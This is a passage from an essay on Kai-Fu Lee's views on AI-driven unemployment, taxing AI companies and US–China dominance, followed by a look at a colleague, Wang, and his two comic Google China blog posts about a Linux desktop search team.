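Most of the essay is about the threat Lee did take seriously, that companies making or using AI would grow very rich while large numbers of people lost their jobs. He thought retraining would help some of them, but jobs that needed creativity and planning were hard to retrain for, and easier jobs that needed a human touch, such as bartending, were limited in number.

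He proposed paying people for "service jobs of love", such as taking an old person to the doctor or mentoring at an orphanage. Heavy taxes on AI companies would fund these jobs and a conditional basic income for people in need who either trained for work or volunteered.

The plan works only in a country with rich AI companies to tax, and Lee expected only the United States and China to have them. Those two countries already had the lead, and better products attract more users, whose data improve the products further. He expected other countries to become economically dependent on these two, taking welfare money in return for letting the foreign companies keep their profits.

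Lee was right about the two leading countries. In 2026 the strongest models came from American companies, and the best downloadable ones came from Chinese companies. But he had assumed that AI would remain a service that its owner controlled. Downloadable models weaken the rest of his argument, because a company in Kenya can run one on its own or rented computers without sending profits to the developer.

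As of August 2026, he expected AI to have the upper hand in every field that involves data. Beijing Daily reported him saying that human value would lie increasingly in intuitive thinking, emotional connection and dealing with other people. This is close to the emotional part of the 2017 list. In 2018 he had called creating a valid reason for human existence, but he no longer puts it first.

### What Wang has written alone

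These are Lee's own views, and they aren't evidence of what Wang thinks. Wang's only known writing is two comic posts on Google's China blog, neither about AI.

The May 2006 post with the joke about string and shortest paths opens with Wang wishing Google could pack a supercomputer into soap bubbles, so that engineers could sit in a sunny yard and blow search products through plastic straws. He then credits Montesquieu with a remark about the advantages of being a Google engineer. The humour relies on a deadpan tone and fake erudition.

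In the second post, *企鹅在北京* ("Penguins in Beijing"), dated 28 June 2007, Wang marks the release of Google's desktop search program for Linux by introducing the Beijing team behind it. He describes his colleagues as a flock of penguins, after the Linux mascot, some greedy and some sleepy. He signs as an engineer at Google's China engineering institute.

Liu Xin had come back from Google's headquarters in March 2006 and built up the team. Liu Li moved Breakpad, a crash-reporting program, to Linux in his spare time. Su Zhe was already well known for writing SCIM, a tool for typing Chinese and other languages on Linux. When another engineer, Chu Zhenyu, had a son during the project, the others urged him to name the boy Qiqi and save E'e for the next child, from *qi'e*, the Chinese for "penguin", but he declined.

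The post also helps identify the blogger. The only technical subject in the 2006 dinner story is "Kernel 2.6", the version of Linux then in use, so the same person probably wrote both posts. Desktop search is also the first product on Sinovation's list of Wang's work at Google. Together, these details make it very likely that the blogger later became the executive dean, and that he worked in Lee's Beijing group.

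His later public remarks are mostly about training students, and the few on technology concern its uses. He is not known to have given his own view of AI risk, safety or regulation in any interview or talk. His profile at Sinovation Ventures describes his focus as engineering and commercialising new AI and training people to do it. It doesn't mention any books, even the one he wrote with the firm's founder.
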